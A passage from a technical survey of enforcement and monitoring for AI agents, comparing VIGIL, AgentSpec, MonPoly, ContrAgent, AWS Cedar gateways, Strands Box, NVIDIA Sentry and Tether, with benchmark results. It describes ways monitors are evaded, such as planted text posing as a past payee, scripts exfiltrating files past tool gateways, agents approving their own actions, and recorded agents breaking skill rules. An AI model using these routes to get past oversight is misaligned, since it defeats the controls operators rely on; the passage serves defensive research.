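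### Results on runs by real agents

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule stated in a skill and 80 did not. They compared it with AgentSpec, Progent and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that read the whole trace and judged it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun released AgentSpec in 2025, and later work on agent monitors commonly uses it as a baseline. An AgentSpec rule consists of a triggering event, conditions to check and an action to take, such as blocking the call. Progent, also from 2025, turns policies into lists of permitted calls.

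| System | Violating runs detected (of 72) | Compliant runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

AgentSpec's low score is due more to the choice of test than to a general weakness. AgentSpec evaluates a rule when the agent proposes the triggering action, but many of these violations depend on earlier events or on which file an earlier step produced. On SafeAgentBench, a set of household-robot tasks where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec detected 93.1 per cent of violations and VIGIL 94.4 per cent. Li and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and added no memory of the trace. Kekatos and colleagues note that AgentSpec supports some rules about history and that a determined user could do more with it.

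VIGIL's score depends on how the test set was built. Li and colleagues kept a violating run only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, so the set leaves out violations that the trace doesn't show. The set also contains almost as many violating runs as compliant ones, while violations are presumably much rarer in normal use. If 10 runs in 1,000 broke a rule and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, it would raise about 10 correct alerts and 99 false ones. That many false alerts would be tolerable if each one led to a quick request for approval, but not if each one ended the run.

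In a second test, Li and colleagues ran agents on published skills from companies including NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare, replacing outside programs with stand-ins that only logged each command. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one case, a Databricks skill told the agent to stop if a command-line tool was out of date, but the agent continued after the version check failed. In other cases, the written rules were flawed. NVIDIA acknowledged a problem with a skill that set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. The researchers report confirmations only for the alerts, so these figures don't show how many violations VIGIL missed.

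### MonPoly on AgentDojo and STAC

Kekatos and colleagues asked whether agent security benchmarks contain enough information to test rules about past events. They fed MonPoly the tool calls from recorded runs of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, without running any agent. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an agent reads while doing office, banking and travel tasks. STAC contains 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads up to a harmful one.

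The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings. A script assigned calls to these types by looking for keywords in tool names. In one STAC run, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and deletes the entry. The script discards the first two calls and records the other two as an approval followed by a destructive action, so MonPoly reports no violation. Another run contains an export with no approval, which MonPoly reports as a violation.

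The rules flagged 71.8 per cent of the STAC attacks. On AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, they flagged 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of 123 runs that contained no attack. In the banking tasks they flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs, because banking agents are meant to make payments. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the general rules are suitable for selecting runs for human review but not for blocking.

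This imprecision comes mostly from the data. AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and then lets it work alone, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. In these runs, "no payment without approval" therefore amounts to "no payment", and a list of forbidden keywords would give the same results. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which agents talk with a simulated user. In 52.5 per cent of them, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. None of the attack benchmarks they examined records clock times, so they cannot be used to test R2.

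Rules that use information the traces do contain worked better. One banking rule flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as the sender or recipient of a past transaction. Compared with flagging every unapproved payment, this rule reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, but it also reduced detection from 79.2 to 70 per cent. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell when the researchers pooled 700 harmless banking runs by many models.

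However, an attacker can exploit this rule. The monitor identified past payees by searching the trace for text in a certain format, and some of that text comes from the attacker. When the researchers planted one line presenting the attacker's account as a past payee, the monitor missed 94 per cent of the transfers it had previously flagged. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99 per cent of cases.

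They fixed this by accepting a payee only if it appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had actually made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before without raising more false alarms. An attacker who could forge a lookup or compromise the bank's records would still succeed. Without planted lines, the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that one was insecure.

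The deeper problem is that the benchmarks lack provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from and whether its source is trustworthy. Kekatos and colleagues wanted to test rules requiring that a trusted payee predate the current session and that each approval name the exact payee and amount, but the benchmarks don't include the necessary fields. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, a session identifier and the level of trust in the source. An enforcer for the accounts agent would also need most of these fields.

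### From replay to live agents

Replaying a recorded run shows which call a monitor would flag first, but not what would have happened next. After a real block, the agent might ask for approval, give up, or look for another way to do the same thing. An attacker who knew about the monitor would also choose different instructions. Replay results also depend on the model that produced the runs. The GPT-4o runs come from a version dated May 2024, and across the 22 models with recorded AgentDojo runs, the general rules' detection rate ranged from 48.4 to 91.7 per cent.

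Researchers who replay an agent's runs have to assume what would have happened after a block. When Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs through ContrAgent, they counted the attack as stopped and the task as failed once anything was blocked. On that basis, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, while the completion rate for attack-free tasks fell from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent. ContrAgent also used each task's reference solution to determine which recipients were legitimate, information that a company deploying an agent would not have.

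Live tests avoid some of these problems. ContrAgent's rules are contracts that pair an assumption about what the agent's surroundings must provide with a guarantee about what the agent must then do. For instance, if the approval service works, the agent must get approval before issuing a refund. Separating the two helps an operator tell whether the agent or its surroundings failed. Xiao and colleagues used these contracts on SOPBench, which tests whether customer-service agents follow written procedures in seven fields, including banking and healthcare.

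| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model as judge | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45 per cent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 per cent. This is strong evidence for enforcing clear procedures in code, although SOPBench suits the method well because the benchmark's procedures are explicit and mostly concern which tools the agent has called and whether those calls succeeded. The live test also showed, as a replay could not, that completion in healthcare fell from 90 to 83 per cent because the agent didn't retry after a block, though it was allowed to.

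Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues ran a simulated mission in which an agent had to send a casualty's record to a medical facility quickly without breaking rules on who may receive it. They used a simple scripted planner that had no information about the rules, so any difference between runs came from enforcement. Without enforcement, the planner always delivered the record but broke a rule in 77 per cent of 400 missions. With enforcement, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85 per cent. Most missions with a refusal still ended in a permitted delivery, and in the rest, no permitted facility was reachable.

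Tests with a scripted planner that responds sensibly to refusals may overstate how well the method works. The researchers also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, under attack. It reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without enforcement and in none of 12 with it. But the enforcer refused an average of 4.6 calls in runs without an attack, compared with 2.4 in runs with one. Twelve runs per condition are too few to give reliable rates.

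### Rules about where data can travel

The casualty mission includes a kind of rule that MFOTL can't fully express. Suppose the accounts agent can set up automatic copying between servers, and the company requires that payroll records never be able to reach an outside server. The agent links the payroll server to the finance server, and later links the finance server to a supplier's portal. Together the two links give payroll records a route out, though neither does alone. To block the second link, a monitor has to check whether any chain of links from the payroll server, however long, leads outside.

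An MFOTL formula can describe a chain of links of any fixed length, but no single formula covers chains of every length. This follows from a standard result in logic that first-order formulas cannot define reachability in networks of unlimited size. The temporal operators don't help, since they range over moments in time, not links between servers. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues conclude that such rules need a separate spatial monitor, which searches the current network for a forbidden route whenever a call might create one.

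They acknowledge that this argument has limits. If a company knows the maximum number of servers in advance, a long formula can cover every possible chain. Temporal logics with recursion can also express reachability. Ordinary code could also run the search in step 2 and pass the answer to a temporal monitor as one more proposition, so the result limits what an MFOTL rule can express by itself, not what an enforcer can do.

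Their framework combines the spatial monitor with a temporal one and a semantic one that examines text. In a set of nine attacks, each monitor alone let 78 per cent succeed, and the best pair let a third succeed. All three stopped every attack without blocking any of nine harmless runs. The same was true of 400 randomly varied scenarios in each of two fields. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, and their semantic monitor only searches for words on a fixed list, so an attacker could get past it by rephrasing.

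### Turning written policy into formal rules

These results all assume that the formal rules have the same meaning as the written ones. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their MonPoly rules themselves, while VIGIL and ContrAgent, like MENTOR, use language models to draft the rules.

In ContrAgent, a model turns a sentence into a formula with blanks. Ordinary code then fills the blanks from a fixed list of testable conditions, such as "this tool is called" or "this argument matches this pattern". The system translates each formula back into English for a person to review. It can also detect rules that contradict each other, but consistent rules may still be wrong. Xiao and colleagues reviewed the rules used in their experiments and leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

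Reviewing an English version of a rule catches some mistakes but not all. The faulty rule `always (send_outside → once approve)` also accepts approvals from before the confidential read, but it might be translated as "the agent sends outside messages only after approval", which sounds like R1. A reviewer would be more likely to notice the difference by looking at example runs and the verdict on each, so MENTOR's method of testing formulas against labelled traces is useful here.

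VIGIL's process is more automatic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafts rules using only the actions, arguments and values that appear in the run. Code then rejects any draft that is malformed or refers to something not in the run, but it can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning. In one case, the written rule restricted bulk calendar changes, but the draft omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

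Drafting rules from the run may also let attackers influence them, because the model's prompt includes text samples from the trace. If those samples contain an attacker's instructions, the model could write a weaker rule. Li and colleagues suggest storing the drafted rules for each skill to save time. Storing them would also prevent this attack if the company drafted and reviewed the rules before any untrusted text arrived.

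Neither paper measures how often the model mistranslates a rule. The nearest evidence is VIGIL's overall performance. Li and colleagues attribute its false alarms, which affected 8 of 80 compliant runs, to faulty translation. When they removed a structured intermediate step from the translation, the share of violations detected fell from 95.8 to 90.3 per cent. A mistranslated rule that no run triggered would not affect these figures.

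Even a faithful translation can cause problems, because written policies contain rules that nobody has strictly applied. Xiao and colleagues formalised the policies of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and checked recorded runs that the benchmark counted as successful. Between 97 and 99 per cent of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. An enforcer that applied this rule literally would have interrupted nearly all of them.

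### Errors in the event mapping

A common objection to formal monitoring is that the proofs and exact semantics concern step 3, while the mistakes happen in steps 1 and 2. In the MonPoly study, for example, the script treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, because "ack" is short for "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains those letters, so inviting a user to Slack counted as human approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40.3 to 63.9 per cent. VIGIL depends just as much on its mapping. When Li and colleagues removed the component that identifies the arguments of commands and scripts, the share of violations it detected fell from 95.8 to 63.9 per cent.

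To measure the problem, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand and found that the corrected script classified 47 of them exactly right. They then repeated the AgentDojo replay with three other classifications. Detection ranged from 69 to 79.9 per cent, and false alarms on harmless runs from 26 to 43.9 per cent. The overall conclusions still hold, but the difference in false alarms is too large for a company to ignore.

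Xiao and colleagues argue that mapping is not the main difficulty when rules depend on simple facts, such as whether the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded. ContrAgent detected 75.1 per cent of violations in recorded SOPBench runs that broke a procedure. Giving it perfect information about the most influential fact raised this only to 75.4 per cent, and they attribute the remaining misses to rules that their library lacked. The argument is convincing for structured tools like those in SOPBench, but the results provide little evidence about shell commands, where many different commands can have the same effect.

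Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found errors of a different kind by attacking their own enforcer. Three tools could place a record on a server without triggering the spatial check, so an agent could copy a record directly to a forbidden location. A live agent found one of these routes by accident. The agent could also approve its own release of a record by calling the tool that grants approvals. They now run a test that tries to put a record somewhere forbidden with every record-placing tool and checks that the enforcer refuses each time. They also record who issued each approval and ignore any that came from the agent. R1 needs the same protection, because it would not restrict an accounts agent that could generate an approve event.

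Such tests can check every tool on a list, but some actions never appear as tool calls. VIGIL missed one violation in a script, secure_archive.py, that was supposed to check an archive before deleting the original file. The script wrote an unencrypted archive and deleted the original immediately. VIGIL's trace contained only the command that started the script, so VIGIL could not apply a rule about the order of those steps. Li and colleagues assume that their trace is complete and propose closer monitoring of the sandbox as future work. To catch this violation, a monitor would need lower-level events, such as the operating-system calls that Tether traces.

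## Where the enforcer sits and what it can see

VIGIL missed the violation in secure_archive.py because it lacked complete mediation, the property that every action that could break a rule passes through the enforcer before it takes effect. Anderson called this property "always invoked".

Complete mediation is relative to a set of actions. If the bank accepts payment orders only from the company's payment service, an enforcer in front of that service can apply R2 to every payment, even though it can't apply R1 because it never sees the agent's messages. An enforcer must also recognise the actions that pass through it. A device that handles every packet leaving the company's network also handles every outside message, but it can't tell a message from a software update if the packets are encrypted.

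Suppose the accounts agent also has a tool called run_script, which the company permits because the monthly reports depend on it. The agent reads a payroll record and then asks to run month_end.py. The script adds up the month's payments, but it also sends the payroll file to an outside server, which R1 is meant to prevent. Scripts can usually do this. Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent process on a laptop typically inherits everything its user can reach, often including the whole network stack, the file system and any credentials in memory.

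The table compares four places where an enforcer could sit.

| Position | What it observes | What it misses | What happens to month_end.py |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation | The text of each proposed call | Everything that happens once the call runs | The call goes through |
| Tool-call gateway | The tool, its arguments, the user's identity and sometimes earlier calls | What a tool does internally, and traffic that takes another route | The call goes through, and only separate network rules can stop the connection |
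| Operating system | Files, processes and connections of programs on the machine | The meaning of encrypted requests, and what tools do on other machines | The enforcer can link the connection to the payroll file and block it |
| Separate network hardware | Traffic leaving the machine, even if an attacker controls the operating system | Changes to local files, and content that the script encrypts itself | The enforcer can block the connection by its destination |

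### Token generation

The earliest an enforcer can act is while the model is still writing the tool call. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary. The surrounding software gives token i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) and randomly draws one token according to these probabilities.

Grammar-constrained decoding changes the token scores before a token is sampled. The developer writes a grammar that defines valid output, for example a tool call with a name from a fixed list and certain arguments. Software turns the grammar into an automaton whose state tracks the text's position in the grammar. Grammars with nested brackets also need a stack. In each state, only some tokens can lead to a valid output. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, and because exp(−∞) =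 0, the model cannot produce it.

Constrained decoding can enforce part of R1. Suppose each tool name is a single token and, after the payroll read, the model would choose send_message with probability 0.6, request_approval with 0.3 and read_record with 0.1. If the automaton rules out send_message while the bit u is true, the other two probabilities scale up to 0.75 and 0.25. Ruling out send_message also blocks messages to colleagues, which R1 permits. The developer could instead allow send_message and restrict the address. But a model that had already started a message to the supplier would then have to finish it with an inside address, and the message might go to somebody who shouldn't read it. Constrained decoding steers the model into a permitted call, whereas an enforcer that refuses a finished call lets the agent reconsider.

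The method guarantees only that every completed output has the form the grammar requires. A grammar can cap a payment at 10,000, but it can't check whether the company owes the payee anything. It can require an eight-digit approval number, but the model could invent one. To exclude invented numbers, the software would have to build the list of genuine approvals into the grammar, and the security would then depend on whoever keeps that list.

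In the example, `run_script("month_end.py")` is a valid call, and the harmful lines are in the file it runs. Even if the model wrote that file itself under a Python grammar, the grammar would allow those lines, because code that opens a connection is as grammatical as code that adds up payments. Banning certain words from scripts helps little, since a program can assemble a banned name from pieces while it runs, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever open a connection. The company also needs control over decoding, so if it rents the model from a provider, it can use only the constraints that the provider offers.

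### The tool-call gateway

A gateway is a server between the agent and its tools that receives every call and forwards only those the policy permits. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells one as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the gateway evaluates each request outside the agent's code, so enforcement does not depend on how the developer built the agent.

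AWS writes these policies in Cedar, its open-source language for access rules. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a type of call under stated conditions. For example, a rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds below 500 dollars. The username comes from the user's login token, and the amount comes from the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the model can't alter the token, but the policy has to treat the amount as untrusted. The gateway blocks any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

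The gateway also removes from the agent's tool list any tool that the policy would always deny. AWS argues that the agent can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists. If the agent guesses the tool's name or finds it in a document, the gateway would still refuse the call.

Cedar leaves out loops and stored state, which makes its rules easy to analyse. AWS's software translates a set of rules into a mathematical formula and checks for mistakes, such as a rule that applies only to customers who are in both the Gold and the Platinum tier. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited editions, and an edit narrows the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 units. The edit newly permits a discount on a limited-edition order of 73 units, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

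Cedar can't enforce R1 alone because it stores no state. It always gives the same decision for identical requests, whatever the state of the system, which AWS presents as a virtue. The accounts agent's three messages to the supplier are identical requests, but R1 needs a different decision for the second. An example in *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) has the same problem. Brooker, an AWS engineer, imagines a gateway that limits each refund to the purchase price and each order to one refund, which would put an exact bound on losses. The Cedar rule he gives checks only the user and whether the amount is below 500, so it would let an agent refund the same order repeatedly.

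AWS has since added rules about sequences of actions. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, a repost of an AWS announcement, describes temporal policies that the gateway enforces using Dogwood, a language built on Cedar. Dogwood can express R1, but Sistla and colleagues note that by default its rules cover at most the last 24 hours. If the agent read a payroll record on Monday and sent the message on Wednesday, the rule would no longer apply. R2 needs only ten minutes of history, so the limit doesn't affect it.

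A gateway can control only the traffic that reaches it, so Brooker relies on ordinary network security to send the agent's traffic there. AWS's runtime, the isolated environment in which the agent runs, blocks packets to anywhere except the gateway. If month_end.py runs inside that environment, its connection to the outside server fails. But if run_script is a tool on another server with its own internet access, the gateway forwards a permitted call and the payroll file leaves from that server. Brooker acknowledges in a footnote that his design needs tools that nobody can misuse for unexpected side effects. He expects most cloud services to meet this condition because their designers already assume hostile clients, but a tool that runs any script it receives does not meet it.

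Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes an AWS preview service that uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures and logs. Before a team accepts a policy change, Greenlight shows which recorded calls the change would have blocked. Greenlight can deploy approved policies to the gateway or to Strands Box, an AWS sandbox that works at a lower level.

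### The operating system

A program can open a file or a connection only through a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. An enforcer that intercepts system calls therefore detects the connection that month_end.py opens, no matter which tool call started the script.

System calls carry little information about what an action means. The kernel handles a request to send bytes to an address, and if the bytes are encrypted, it can't distinguish a payment of 12,000 from a request for a bank balance. R2 is therefore much easier to enforce at a gateway, where the amount is a named argument.

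Strands Box tries to combine the two levels. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it confines the agent with macOS's built-in sandbox and leaves four ways out. Two interpreters run the agent's shell commands and Python code, a broker forwards its MCP tool calls, and a network gateway handles its web requests. Each of the four needs a Dogwood engine's approval to act and writes to a shared history. A rule can therefore block outgoing web requests after the agent reads from a customer-data folder through either a shell command or a Python script. The same rule for the payroll folder would stop month_end.py.

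The rule works only if the read appears in the history. Users can use a configuration file to give the agent direct access to certain files, and the operating system then handles reads and writes without notifying the policy engine. If the company granted access to the payroll folder this way, the script could read it and the rule would never apply. Strands Box also protects credentials. It gives the agent placeholders for configured keys and inserts the real values into outgoing requests, so a script that prints its environment variables gets only the placeholders.

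All this adds code to the trusted computing base. Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, concedes that interpreters and protocol interceptors are complex and that a bug in them could let an action bypass the policy. AWS has tested the code and fuzzed it, feeding in large numbers of generated inputs to look for failures, but that falls short of the proof Anderson had in mind.

### Separate network hardware

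An enforcer inside the operating system stops working if the agent takes over that system. To address this, NVIDIA's Sentry security software runs on a separate computer, a BlueField-4 network card with its own processor (NVIDIA, 2026). The card sits on the machine's only path to the AI model, so it can inspect what the agent sends to the model and cut off the agent's access.

Sentry's gateway intercepts the agent's network traffic in both directions without needing the agent's cooperation. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's page, the gateway decrypts the traffic and checks each request against written rules. Sentry also reads the memory of the agent's container or virtual machine from outside to detect tampering or misbehaviour that the traffic doesn't show.

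NVIDIA gives no test results for these claims. By its account, Sentry could block a connection from month_end.py to a forbidden destination even if the script had first disabled every protection on the host. Blocking by content is harder because the script could encrypt the payroll file before sending it, and the data would still be unreadable after the gateway decrypted the connection. If the script deleted the file instead, no packet would leave the machine and the gateway would have nothing to check.

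NVIDIA also says that Sentry contains threats within milliseconds. Containing a threat after detecting it is weaker than holding an action until the enforcer has decided. NVIDIA claims that BlueField-4 enforces policies at up to 800 gigabits per second. At that speed, 100 megabytes can leave in one millisecond, more than enough for a payroll file. For R1, the company would need the gateway to hold each request while it checks the rule.

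### How Tether works out what a command did

Tether, the system from Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, works at the operating-system level and runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. Unlike Strands Box, it tracks where the contents of each file came from.

Its component for observing commands, Isolate, places a temporary layer over the real file system. The command can read existing files, but anything it writes goes into the layer. Isolate records the command's system calls and reconstructs which processes it started and which files each one read. It then summarises thousands of system calls as a short sequence of abstract actions. There are eleven kinds of action, including read, write, copy, delete and uploadNet (sending a file over the network).

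The abstract action that Isolate records depends on what a process has read. When a process writes to a file, Isolate records a write if the process has read no other file, a copy if it has read one, and a concatenation if it has read several. If the process prints output, Isolate records a read of every file the process has read, because the output goes back to the agent. If the process contacts a server after reading local files, Isolate records an upload of each of those files.

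These summaries deliberately overestimate data flow. A script that reads a.txt and then writes an unrelated sentence to b.txt counts as copying a.txt to b.txt. Reconstructing the true data flow from system calls is impossible in general, so Sistla and colleagues accept some false blocks to avoid missing real flows.

When month_end.py runs, Isolate records that it read the payroll file and holds its request to the outside server at a local proxy. Isolate reports this as an upload of the payroll file to that server. If the policy forbids the upload, the proxy drops the request and Tether discards the temporary layer.

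A script often needs a reply to a network request before it can continue, so Tether allows or blocks each request as it arrives, based on the command's actions up to that point. If the script later breaks a rule, Tether discards its file changes but can't undo the requests already sent.

### Labels that follow the data

Tether's policies refer to labels attached to files and servers. In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, each label has two parts. One is confidentiality, with the levels Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and the other is integrity, with Trusted < Untrusted. The labels form a lattice, which means that any two of them have a least upper bound, or join, written ⊔. Here the join takes the more restrictive level in each part:

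`(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)`

A file that combines data from two sources gets the join of their labels, so mixing sensitive data with public data can't make the sensitive data public.

The engine keeps a label σ(f) for each file f, a label T for everything the agent has read into its own context, and the agent's current privilege level. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main updates are:

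- Read f: T becomes T ⊔ σ(f).
- Write to f: σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T.
- Copy f to g: σ(g) becomes σ(f).

In the paper's example of the repeated upload, the inventory, servers.csv, has the confidentiality level Sensitive, and report.txt starts as Public. The rule permits an upload to the outside site only if the file is Public.

| Step | Abstract action | σ(report.txt) before | Decision | σ(report.txt) after |
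|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload report.txt | Public | Allow | Public |
| 2 | Copy servers.csv to report.txt | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| 3 | Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

The rule still works if the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, because the label carries over with each copy. It also lets the agent upload a different report copied from a public template.

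A rule about past events has trouble blocking uploads of copied inventory data while still allowing the harmless report. In Dogwood, one pattern can catch an upload that follows a direct copy, but an upload that follows a copy of that copy needs another pattern. With m ways of copying a file, covering up to k copies in a row takes m + m² + ... + mᵏ patterns. For three ways and four copies, that is 120 patterns, and none of them catches an upload after a fifth copy. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent accessed the inventory, but it would also block the harmless report.

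Labels are less precise once data has passed through the model. The cp command copies the inventory without showing it to the agent, so T stays Public. If the agent reads the inventory instead, T becomes Sensitive, because anything the agent writes afterwards might depend on the inventory. The full test policy then forbids sending anything to outside sites. In the accounts example, Tether would therefore block the harmless query to the supplier after the payroll read, just as R1 does. It would keep blocking the query even after a human approved it, because no action in the current version lowers T. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add one.

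The initial labels also have to be correct. The company assigns them by file name or location, and the test policy treats a file that matches no pattern as Public and Trusted. If an employee saved a payroll export in an unlisted folder, Tether would let the agent upload it.

### Proofs about runs of any length

The test policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, so it is hard to tell by reading it whether the rules leave a gap. Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside Lean, so the monitor executes the same definition that the proofs are about.

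Some proofs apply to every policy in the language. For example, adding a permissive rule never overrides a rule that denies an action, and reordering the rules never changes a decision. Other proofs cover seven properties of the test policy, such as that secret data never enters the agent's context and that nothing reaches a blocked host. These properties hold for every permitted sequence of abstract actions, however long.

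A proof by induction can cover runs of any length. For example, the claim that T never rises above Sensitive holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it still holds after some number of actions. Of the eleven possible actions, only reading a file and receiving data from the network change T, and the policy permits them only if the source is Sensitive or lower. Since T was also Sensitive or lower, the join of the two is as well. The claim therefore holds after the next action too, and so after any number of actions. But a search through all runs of up to twenty actions would not rule out a violation at the twenty-first.

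The full property is harder to prove because it refers to the data as well as the labels. The proof has to show that data labeled Secret at the start can't lose that label on the way to the agent, for instance through a series of copies.

Sistla and colleagues used a language model to draft the proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so a mistaken proof fails. If the property is false, the model can look for a sequence of actions that breaks it, and Lean checks that too. If the model finds neither a proof nor such a sequence, the question stays open. Lean can't check whether the property is the one the company wanted, so a person still has to read the statement.

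The proofs also assume that Isolate reports the right actions. If it missed a way of copying files, data could leak even though the theorem remained true. To look for such gaps, the researchers generated random chains of file operations whose correct labels they knew. They ran each operation using a randomly chosen method, such as a shell pipeline or a direct transfer inside the kernel, and compared Isolate's results with the correct ones. They also had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to defeat the system on ten tasks. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version, partly because Isolate didn't track hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the model's success rate was zero.

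### What Tether blocked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which a coding agent does a normal task and sometimes a hidden harmful one too. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software that runs as several connected services. The researchers compared Tether with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. They tested Auto Mode with its default instructions and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

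| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto Mode with the policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

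Tether is clearly better on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but interrupted only a third as many harmless runs as Tether, so a company might reasonably prefer it there. But Auto Mode failed to detect attacks hidden inside scripts, which is the problem month_end.py poses.

Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 involved undeclared outside hosts. Sistla and colleagues defend these as correct refusals that a later version could turn into questions for the user. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opens secret files even if it finds nothing in them.

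The researchers refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces and revising rules that performed badly. They set each task's labels and permitted hosts without using information about the hidden tasks. But they report no results on traces held out from this tuning, so the false-block rates may be higher on new work.

The attack counts include only runs in which every action happened in the foreground and Isolate could trace and model it. They leave out attacks that use background processes or databases, "purely semantic" attacks, such as inserting malicious code into a file that the agent has permission to edit, and runs that the researchers couldn't replay. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that Tether stopped every attack that broke one of its rules through a channel it could follow. This is good evidence that the tracing and the policy work as designed, but it doesn't show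 what share of all attacks Tether would stop. When a language model tried to defeat Tether, a second model likewise discarded any out-of-scope commands, although a real attacker would prefer those commands.

Sistla and colleagues do not say how many attacks they excluded. They report that 28.2 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of LinuxArena runs are semantic, and that Tether could intercept another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, by blocking background processes and databases. They do not make clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all replayable runs, only 35.5 per cent of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 6.4 per cent of LinuxArena runs were in scope. If they are percentages of only the excluded runs, 35.5 and 6.4 per cent of the exclusions are unexplained.

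Blocking background processes and databases would close much of the gap, but it would also stop the many ordinary programming tasks that involve starting a server or querying a database. The paper doesn't report how many harmless runs this stricter policy would block.

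## Bounded model checking of policies and enforcers

Tether's proofs cover runs of any length, but Sistla and colleagues had to write the policy language inside the Lean proof assistant to get them. Bounded model checking takes less work but gives a weaker result. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) defines it as determining whether a property can fail in a run of at most k steps. If it can, the checker returns a run that breaks the property.

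Developers can use bounded model checking before deployment on a model that combines the policy, the enforcer and an agent. The modeled agent stands in for a language model and can choose any action it has a tool for at every step, however unlikely a real agent would be to choose it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model in this way, as a "non-deterministic adversary". This assumption removes the need to describe a large language model's choices exactly, which nobody can do. It also makes a check that finds no violations more useful, because an enforcer that stops every forbidden sequence of actions also stops those a prompt injection would cause.

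### A search for runs that break R1

Suppose a developer writes an enforcer for R1 that stores two bits, c and ok. Bit c becomes true when the agent reads a confidential record, and ok becomes true when a human approves something. The enforcer allows an outside message if c is false or ok is true. The developer forgot to clear ok when the agent reads another record.

The model adds the bit u from the correct version of R1, which is true when outside messages are forbidden, and a bit called bad, which records a violation. All four bits start as false and change as follows:

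- A confidential read makes c and u true.
- An approval makes ok true and u false.
- An outside message can go out only if c is false or ok is true. It makes bad true if u is true.
- Any other action changes nothing.

Let s stand for the values of the four bits. I(s) means that s is the starting state, T(s, s′) means that one action leads from s to s′, and B(s) means that bad is true in s. The enforcer lets through a violation within k actions if and only if this formula has a solution:

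`I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ ... ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ ... ∨ B(sₖ))`

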